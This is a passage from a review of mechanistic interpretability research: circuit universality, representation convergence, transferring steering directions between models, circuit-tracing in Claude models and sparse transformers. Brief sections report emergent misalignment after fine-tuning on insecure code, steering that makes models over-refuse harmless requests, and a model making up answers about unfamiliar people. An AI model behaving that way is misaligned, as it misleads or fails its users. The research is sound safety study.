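so the calendar network's method of adding angles is a special case. With $m=1$, "three days after Tuesday" gives Friday a score of 2, Thursday and Saturday 1.25 each, and every other day less than zero.

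But $m$ can also be 2 or 3, and those choices solve the task just as well. With $m=3$, each day is 154 degrees further round the circle than the day before, so the nearest days to Friday on the circle are Wednesday and Sunday. A researcher who studied a copy with $m=1$ would correctly predict that a little noise causes errors of one day, but that prediction would fail on a copy with $m=3$, where the errors would mostly be two days.

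Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. In one network that combined reorderings of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in the 120 output scores, and removing the rest did no harm. But over 50 random starts on the same group, networks of the same design learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Networks had only a loose tendency to learn simpler matrices, which was weaker than the researchers had expected.

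They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. It also makes claims about two models harder to rank. These networks share an algorithm if the description is only "turn the operations into matrices and multiply them", but not if it must also state which matrices.

There is some evidence that language models share circuits too. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have found induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, in several language models. But often there is no evidence either way. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when they retrain the same architecture.

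### Are representations converging?

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a large model, so researchers often compare models by their representations, the activations that a set of inputs produces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that representations are becoming more alike as models improve, even between image models and text models. It suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

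Their test, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, is whether two models place the same data points close together. One way to measure this is to find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models and compute the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of input $i$ in models A and B. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. The measure doesn't depend on which neuron or direction represents what, so it can compare a vision model given photographs with a language model given their captions.

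Critics have since questioned both the measurements and the conclusion. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the technical case. On their view, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the alignment may come from a growing number of chance correlations. It is easy to see how this could happen with measures that fit one model's activations to another's. If someone uses regression to predict random numbers from other random numbers on 1,000 inputs, the fit explains about 10% of the variance with 100 predictors and about 50% with 500. Larger models supply more predictors, so they can look more alike even if nothing connects them. (Neighbour overlap involves no fitting, so it avoids this particular problem.)

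*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that representations cannot converge to the underlying reality because that reality is not a representation.

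Two models can also have similar representations without using the same algorithm. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared transformers with recurrent networks on synthetic tasks, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It found moderate similarity even on tasks where every model performed near chance. On those tasks, the similarity can't come from a shared correct solution, but the models may have picked up the same structure from the data.

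### Comparing features in two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers individual features to compare. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that respond to the same things in two models are also arranged similarly relative to one another within each model. Two arrangements can match in this sense even if one is rotated relative to the other.

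The researchers first paired features from different models whose activations rose and fell on the same tokens. They then compared the features' directions using two measures. One, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that line up the two sets of directions. The other compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. For middle layers of two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The comparison of distances gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. So the two arrangements are related, but one is not simply a rotated copy of the other.

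Groups of features about one subject often matched too. In two small Pythia models, 126 features for calendar words scored 0.65 on SVCCA, and shuffling the pairs reduced this to 0.07. Features for countries matched well in the Pythia models, but their similarity between two Gemma models was not statistically significant.

These high scores describe only the features that passed several filters, not the whole of either dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. The filters removed many bad matches and usually kept about 20% of the pairs. Both models in each comparison also had to split text into the same tokens, and most of the model pairs came from a single developer's model family. Lan and colleagues conclude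 that many features are specific to one SAE.

### Moving a direction into another model

A more practical test of shared features is to build a tool in one model and use it in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Any model could be the source of a tool and any other model its target, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

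For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source's activations $x$ to the target's:

$$\hat y = xW+b$$

They fitted the map $W$ by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $W$. This needs no labels, only the activations of both models on the same text. They then used the map to transfer three tools from one model to the other. The first was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second was a correctness direction, derived from 50 questions with labelled answers and used to pick the candidate answer that scored highest along it. The third was a probe that classified reviews as positive or negative.

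To score the refusal and correctness directions, the researchers computed the recovery,

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the target's own tool and $E_{\text{carried}}$ the result with the imported one. Suppose that a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests and that its own refusal direction raises this to 52%. An imported direction that raises it to 29% has a recovery of 27/50, or 54%. One that raises it to 53% has a recovery of 102%, so it works slightly better than the native direction.

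The ratio is unreliable when the native tool has little effect, because the denominator is then small. So Armstrong and colleagues left out targets whose own tool barely worked. They did not use Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. This left 100 pairs.

They tested the correctness direction on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows recovery for refusal and correctness, but plain accuracy for sentiment. The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

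| Prompts used to fit the map | Added refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

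A negative recovery means the answers chosen with the tool were less accurate than the model's answers without it. On ARC, the targets averaged about 57% without a tool and 79% with their own direction. Guessing at random among four answers would therefore give a recovery of about −145%, close to the result for random directions.

The task prompts were unlabelled texts of the kind the tool works on, such as harmful and harmless instructions for the refusal direction. A few prompts were enough. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, recovery for refusal already averaged 102%, although the worst of 500 runs reached only 44%. Model size and family made little difference. For example, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one.

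These prompts matter because a regression learns how two models correspond only along directions in which its training data vary. Choose axes along which the source's training activations vary independently, and let $s_i$ be the total squared variation along axis $i$. If $\delta_i$ is the tool's component along that axis and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, ridge regression shrinks the component by the factor $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. The coverage score is the fraction of the tool's length that remains:

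$$c=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\,\delta_i\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}}$$

For example, a tool might have components 0.6 and 0.8, with $\lambda=1$. If the training prompts vary by 99 along the first axis but only 0.25 along the second, the map keeps 99% of the first component and 20% of the second. The coverage is 0.62, and the imported tool points in the wrong direction. If new prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 19, the map keeps 95% of the second component and the coverage rises to 0.96.

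In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. But prompts on the right topic do not guarantee good coverage. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the improvement on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. It was fitted on questions alone, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

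How far models' representations appear to converge also depends on the data used to compare them. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map from one model's activations to another's, using prompts from one of nine domains. On new prompts from the same domain, the map explained about half of the variance in the second model's activations. On the other eight domains, it did worse than always predicting the average. The researchers suggest that convergence is better understood as agreement within the regions covered by the data used to fit the map.

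Besides random directions in the target, Armstrong and colleagues tested random source directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. These recovered 0% of the refusal effect. They did not run this control on a map also fitted on harmful and harmless instructions. Such a map might turn many different source directions towards the target's refusal direction, and the same control would show whether it does.

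Importing a tool doesn't always save work. Anyone with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can build a refusal direction in the target itself, and a direction built this way recovered 97% of the effect. The refusal result is therefore useful as evidence that the two models have corresponding directions. Importing the sentiment probe did save labels. When the map included ten unlabelled reviews, the imported probe was about 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

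The experiments tested only single directions in transformer language models. They did not cover SAE features or circuits, or recurrent or image models. Importing the refusal direction changed what the target model did, which is evidence that the same direction causally controls refusal in both models. The two models could still compute refusal in different ways.

### When random directions work too

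*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows why the controls matter. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated requests. Syed measured it by counting how many replies to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure programming. Each model gave 4 such replies before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

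In each model, Syed took the difference between the average activations after and before fine-tuning, and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. This removed between 21 and 51 of the affected replies. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions of the same length removed far fewer, so the direction itself mattered. The result for Gemma was borderline.

Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions from one model to another. Six of the twelve ordered pairs showed a substantial effect. For example, a direction from Qwen reduced the affected replies in Llama from 79 to 33. But in all six pairs, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect, and Syed describes the two effects as comparable. The imported directions may therefore have changed the models' behaviour only by disrupting it. They may also have been longer than the models'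 own directions, since Llama had hardly reacted to random directions in the earlier test.

Armstrong and colleagues got much better results than Syed, and it isn't clear why. Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, so poor coverage is a possible cause, but Armstrong and colleagues succeeded with maps fitted on 512 task prompts alone, so a useful map doesn't need thousands. Syed also worked at the last layer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually moved the refusal direction at the middle of the network, where the models' representations were more alike. And a change that fine-tuning has just made to one model may have no close counterpart in another, unlike refusal, which developers train into most chat models. Varying these factors one at a time could separate the explanations.

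### Testing for a shared interpretation

Moving a direction from one model to another tests whether they share a feature, but it can't establish that they share an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for a shared algorithm that doesn't require knowing what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

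Nobody can list every such network, so they make a sample. Starting from a model, they alter components that play no part in its circuit for a task. The altered copies should still run the same algorithm. They then ask whether the model's representations are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of a second model. If both models run the same algorithm, each should be closer about half of the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons, one starting from each model, and $s$ counting how often the altered copy is at least as close, the score is

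$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the altered copy wins 110 of them, congruity is 0.9; if it wins 180, congruity is 0.2. The altered copies show how much variation to expect within a single algorithm, so the method doesn't need an absolute threshold for how similar two representations must be.

Sun and Toneva first checked the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 varied networks from each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Networks with different sorting solutions had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so congruity also reflected partial similarity.

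They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found different circuits for this in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. For this task, a researcher could therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

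The method still requires someone to find each model's circuit first, since the altered copies have to leave it intact. The answer also depends on how abstract an interpretation is. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most

$$\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' representations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the networks that implement each interpretation can differ among themselves. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, which makes $\kappa$ large, and then similar representations guarantee very little. "It multiplies matrices" is a vague interpretation of this kind for the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, and naming the matrices would make $\kappa$ smaller but would also divide those networks into separate groups.

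## How much of a network's computation can be explained?

Sun and Toneva's test can show that two networks share an algorithm, but only after someone has found the circuits involved. Researchers can score a circuit in several ways, and it can do well on one of them while most of the network remains unexplained.

### Scoring an explanation

In Sun and Toneva's example sentence, John gives Mary a drink. Let $m$ measure the model's behaviour on such sentences as its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many of them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats a network as a graph $G$ of nodes joined by weighted edges, and a circuit $C$ as a part of that graph. To find the faithfulness of $C$, a researcher holds the activations outside it fixed, often at their averages, and calculates what share of the behaviour remains, as in the study of vision transformers.

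In an invented example, the full model scores "Mary" above the alternative by $m(G)=4.0$ points, the gap falls to zero when the researcher freezes everything, and the circuit alone produces a gap of $m(C)=3.4$. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.4/4.0, or 85%.

Completeness is about whether the circuit includes everything that can produce the behaviour. Imagine that attention head P copies "Mary" to the output, and that head Q takes over only if P fails. A circuit that contains P but not Q can still score 85%. To find the gap, the researcher damages the circuit and the full network in the same way and compares the results. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit, the difference

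$$\left|\,m(G\setminus K)-m(C\setminus K)\,\right|$$

should be small. If removing P leaves the full network with a lead of 3.0 but the circuit with only 0.3, the difference is 2.7, and the researcher knows that something is missing.

A minimal circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Removing nodes one at a time is a poor test of this, because two nodes that duplicate each other will both look useless. A node $v$ therefore earns its place if there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which

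$$\left|\,m(C\setminus K)-m(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))\,\right|$$

is large. A circuit of 20 nodes has over a million possible sets $K$, so in practice people check only some of them.

For a replacement model, the usual measure is the loss it adds when it takes the place of the original. *DLM-Scope* used this difference for SAEs. People often convert it into a share:

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{replacement}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

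where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after deleting the part that the replacement imitates. With losses of 3.0 for the original, 3.2 for the replacement and 5.0 after deletion, the share is 90%. If deletion did more damage and raised the loss to 13, the same replacement would score 98%. In both cases the added loss is 0.2, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 18% on (geometric) average. The added loss is therefore easier to interpret than the percentage.

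All these scores compare outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) calls agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the model's intermediate values. For example, if a calendar network works by adding angles, a table of weekdays is a behaviourally faithful explanation of it but not an explanatorily faithful one, because looking up a day in the table doesn't correspond to any step in the network.

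They also ask that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each part it covers. Otherwise someone could describe every component as "a mathematical function", which would be true and useless. They measure the total cost of an explanation in bits:

$$\text{total length}=\text{length of the explanation}+\text{length of the corrections}$$

Listing the calendar network's 49 answers takes about 138 bits. If the rule "add and wrap around at seven" gets all but three of them right, the corrections take about 25 bits, so the rule is the better explanation if stating it takes fewer than 113 bits. An explanation of the network's internal steps would also need corrections to the intermediate values. The number of bits needed to state a rule depends on what the reader already knows, so Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing the acceptable error first and then looking for the simplest explanation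 that meets it.

### What a score on one task leaves out

Suppose that the circuit for "John and Mary" gives "Mary" a lead of 6.0 on half of the sentences and 0.8 on the other half, while the full model's lead is always 4.0. The circuit's average lead is 3.4, so its faithfulness is still 85%, even though its lead differs from the model's on every sentence. Reporting the typical error per sentence would reveal this.

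A bigger limitation is that the score covers only the behaviour someone chose to test. The same model also closes brackets, translates and recalls capitals, and a circuit for choosing between two names explains none of that. Even the nodes in the circuit are explained only for this task, since an attention head that copies names here may do something else on legal texts or computer code, where nobody has examined it. The 85% is a share of one behaviour, and researchers can't calculate a share of the whole because they have no agreed list of a language model's behaviours.

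### Adding around a circle

The most fully explained networks are tiny ones trained on arithmetic. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it used trigonometry. The calendar network adds days using the same algorithm.

The network has to compute $a+b$ and wrap around at $p$, which is 7 for weekdays. Each input becomes an angle, $\omega a$ or $\omega b$, with $\omega=2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and the last position ends up with $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$. The network still has to turn this combined angle into an answer. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

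$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c=\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

With $k=1$, Friday scores 1 for "three days after Tuesday" and its neighbours score 0.62. That lead of 0.38 is enough for seven days, but on a clock with 100 positions the correct answer would lead its neighbours by only 0.002, and a little noise could reverse the order. The network can avoid this by adding the scores for several values of $k$, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With $k=1$, 2 and 3 together, the correct weekday scores 3 and each of the others exactly −0.5, so the lead rises from 0.38 to 3.5.

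This account covers everything from input to output and is specific enough to check against the weights. Researchers can test whether the learned codes for the numbers consist of a few waves, and whether the network still works when they delete everything else. Chughtai and colleagues ran the deletion test on their related networks.

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using an explanation to prove how well a network performs. Anyone can prove the accuracy of a weekday network without understanding it, by running it on all 49 inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. A proof for such a model would have to use some regularity in the weights to cover many inputs at once, so a short proof that guarantees high accuracy is evidence that someone has found a real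 one.

Here is how such a proof could go for the weekday network. Write each of its scores as the trigonometric formula plus an error, and use the weights to show that no error exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the correct answer loses $\varepsilon$ and a rival gains it, so the network is certain to be right on every input if

$$3.5>2\varepsilon$$

The proof succeeds when the formula describes the network well enough to make $\varepsilon$ small, but it guarantees nothing if the network is computing something else, because the errors are then large.

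But a proof can also fail when the explanation is nearly right. Suppose the error is the sum of 100 small leftovers, each at most 0.05 in size. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will usually be about 0.5 or less. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives $\varepsilon=5$, far above the inequality's limit of 1.75. To lower this bound, the researcher would have to explain the leftovers too. A large model has many more of them, so this kind of proof is very hard to extend beyond small networks.

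### From arithmetic to a sentence

The sentence about John and Mary comes from a 2022 study of the best-known circuit in an ordinary language model. Researchers worked out how GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finds the indirect object. In outline, some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use this to direct attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers introduced the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality to judge this account.

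The circuit explains less of GPT-2 than the trigonometric algorithm explains of its network. The small transformer was trained only on modular addition, so explaining its answers explains nearly all of its computation. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web text, and sentences with this structure make up a tiny part of that text. The account of the circuit also mostly describes what each group of heads does, and gives no formula that predicts the scores for every possible pair of names.

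Each result took people a lot of work and covered a single behaviour. The next step was to automate the search, so that a researcher could type in any prompt and get a draft explanation.

### Tracing one prompt through a large model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed such a method at Anthropic. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the models' MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

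$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

and training penalises both the errors in $\hat y$ and the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at each token.

Replacing all of the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with no more than 80% confidence, since those with higher confidence are often easy.

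To study a particular prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model's run and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the MLP's. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of the error terms.

The advantage of this construction is that the input to every feature becomes a simple sum. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

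$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from $s$ to $t$. An attribution graph has the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs as its nodes, and these contributions as its edges. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes those that hardly affect the answer. For one prompt about an acronym, the standard setting left 55 nodes.

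*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened too, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the original model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

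Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph the error terms account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or words rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that affect the answer more. This is different from the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term. One representative graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement.

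The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of each node's input comes from error terms, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of a five-step path is accounted for. This is one reason to let features write to several layers at once, which shortens paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with this cross-layer design, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But a shorter path may omit steps that the original model takes. In one graph with separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version omits this interaction, whether or not it happens in the model.

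The researchers also tested the graphs against the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The differences grew considerably from layer to layer, so a graph is more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

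Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the developers' own rough judgement, on prompts they picked. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also found that Haiku chose rhymes before writing the line that led up to them, but they could find features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the plan in the other poems or there was no plan.

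Some of the failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show how attention found it by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. The older work on two-head circuits had explained that step. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the answer is B, the graph shows the model copying the letter but not how it determined that B was right.

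Error terms can take over a graph completely. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace why it refused. This is an awkward case, since a safety researcher would particularly want to understand a refusal like that. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive, although an answer may depend on one of them being switched off. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why it makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher needs to know why the first group stayed inactive. (A further concern is that training a dictionary again on the same model can give different features.)

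Ordinary addition is a good comparison with the small networks. Ameisen and colleagues examined how Haiku completes sums such as 36 + 59. Some features look up pairs of final digits, so that 6 and 9 promote answers ending in 5, and others estimate the size of the total. Haiku combines these partial results, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Other researchers, starting from the model's representations of numbers, have found something closer to the circular method. Both groups may be describing the same mechanism, but nobody has reduced it to a formula like the one for modular addition.

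Addition was also the easiest case to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They still mislabelled features when they relied only on sample texts. For example, they thought a feature that responds to the pair 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". Such mistakes are probably more common with features for refusal or deception, where no complete list of inputs exists.

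Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended the method on other models.

### A small but influential part of the activations

In a newer Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that make a model likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't try to reconstruct all of its activations.

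Their tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for differences between layers, but the correction comes from a causal measurement. The researchers measured how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and averaged this over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

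where $t'$ is the position $t$ or any later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ before computing the word scores gives a list of words that it tends to promote. Averaging over many texts matters, because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from whatever the model happens to be doing with it in one sentence.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For $(4+17)\times2+7$, the lens found 21, 42 and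 49 in successively later layers of Opus.

The lens directions account for little of the network's activations. At any position, about 25 of them are active above chance, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance. To test whether the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for each hidden intermediate step, without using the lens. They split each probe into a part that the lens directions could express, which typically carried 10–15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from altering the lens directions in later layers.

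An explanation that captures little of the variance can therefore still capture much of the effect on a particular behaviour. Conversely, a replacement model might reproduce 90% of the variance but miss the part that determines an answer. This is a reason to be careful with the reconstruction errors reported for SAEs and transcoders, including the 21.7% for Haiku's largest transcoder.

The model also uses the other 90%. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it had information about the language in some other form, which it used for writing. In a wider test, the researchers removed the ten strongest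 lens directions at every position. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to almost zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

The researchers compare this small set of directions to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, in which a limited amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, but the experiments don't depend on that comparison. The directions predictably affect what the model says, since the researchers selected them for that. The experiments on hidden steps are more informative, because the exchanged word was never part of the output. The lens only has directions for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Exchanging number words often failed, which could mean that the model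 handles small numbers elsewhere or that the lens has the wrong directions for them.

In terms of the grades, this is reading and causal control, with some evidence about the order of the steps. It does not explain how the network gets from "spider" to 8, or the automatic processing that makes up most of the activations.

### Training a network to be readable

All of these methods start with a network that is already trained. Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand, but it then performs somewhat worse.

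Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the others to zero, eventually leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

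For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task to a fixed standard with all other nodes frozen at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

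One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces one value that is positive for either kind of opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Near the end, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening quote and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. Every weight in the circuit has a role in this description.

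Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists, a failure the researchers had not yet seen. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

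These are the most detailed mechanisms anyone has described in a language model, but the models are small, and the researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted manually because those circuits looked simple. Each took about a day to interpret. The circuits also cover only part of what their components do. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning on ordinary code.

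Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed made it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller, so a larger model can recover some of the loss. But sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable stand-in for the dense one. The results so far are preliminary, and a stand-in may not work in the same way as the original.

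Less drastic changes can reduce performance less. In 2022, researchers used a different activation function to increase the share of MLP neurons that respond to a single concept, without making the model worse at predicting text. This makes individual neurons easier to label but doesn't simplify the connections between them. At the other extreme, a tool called Tracr translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network is readable because someone already knew the algorithm, so Tracr is more useful for testing interpretability methods than for making capable models.

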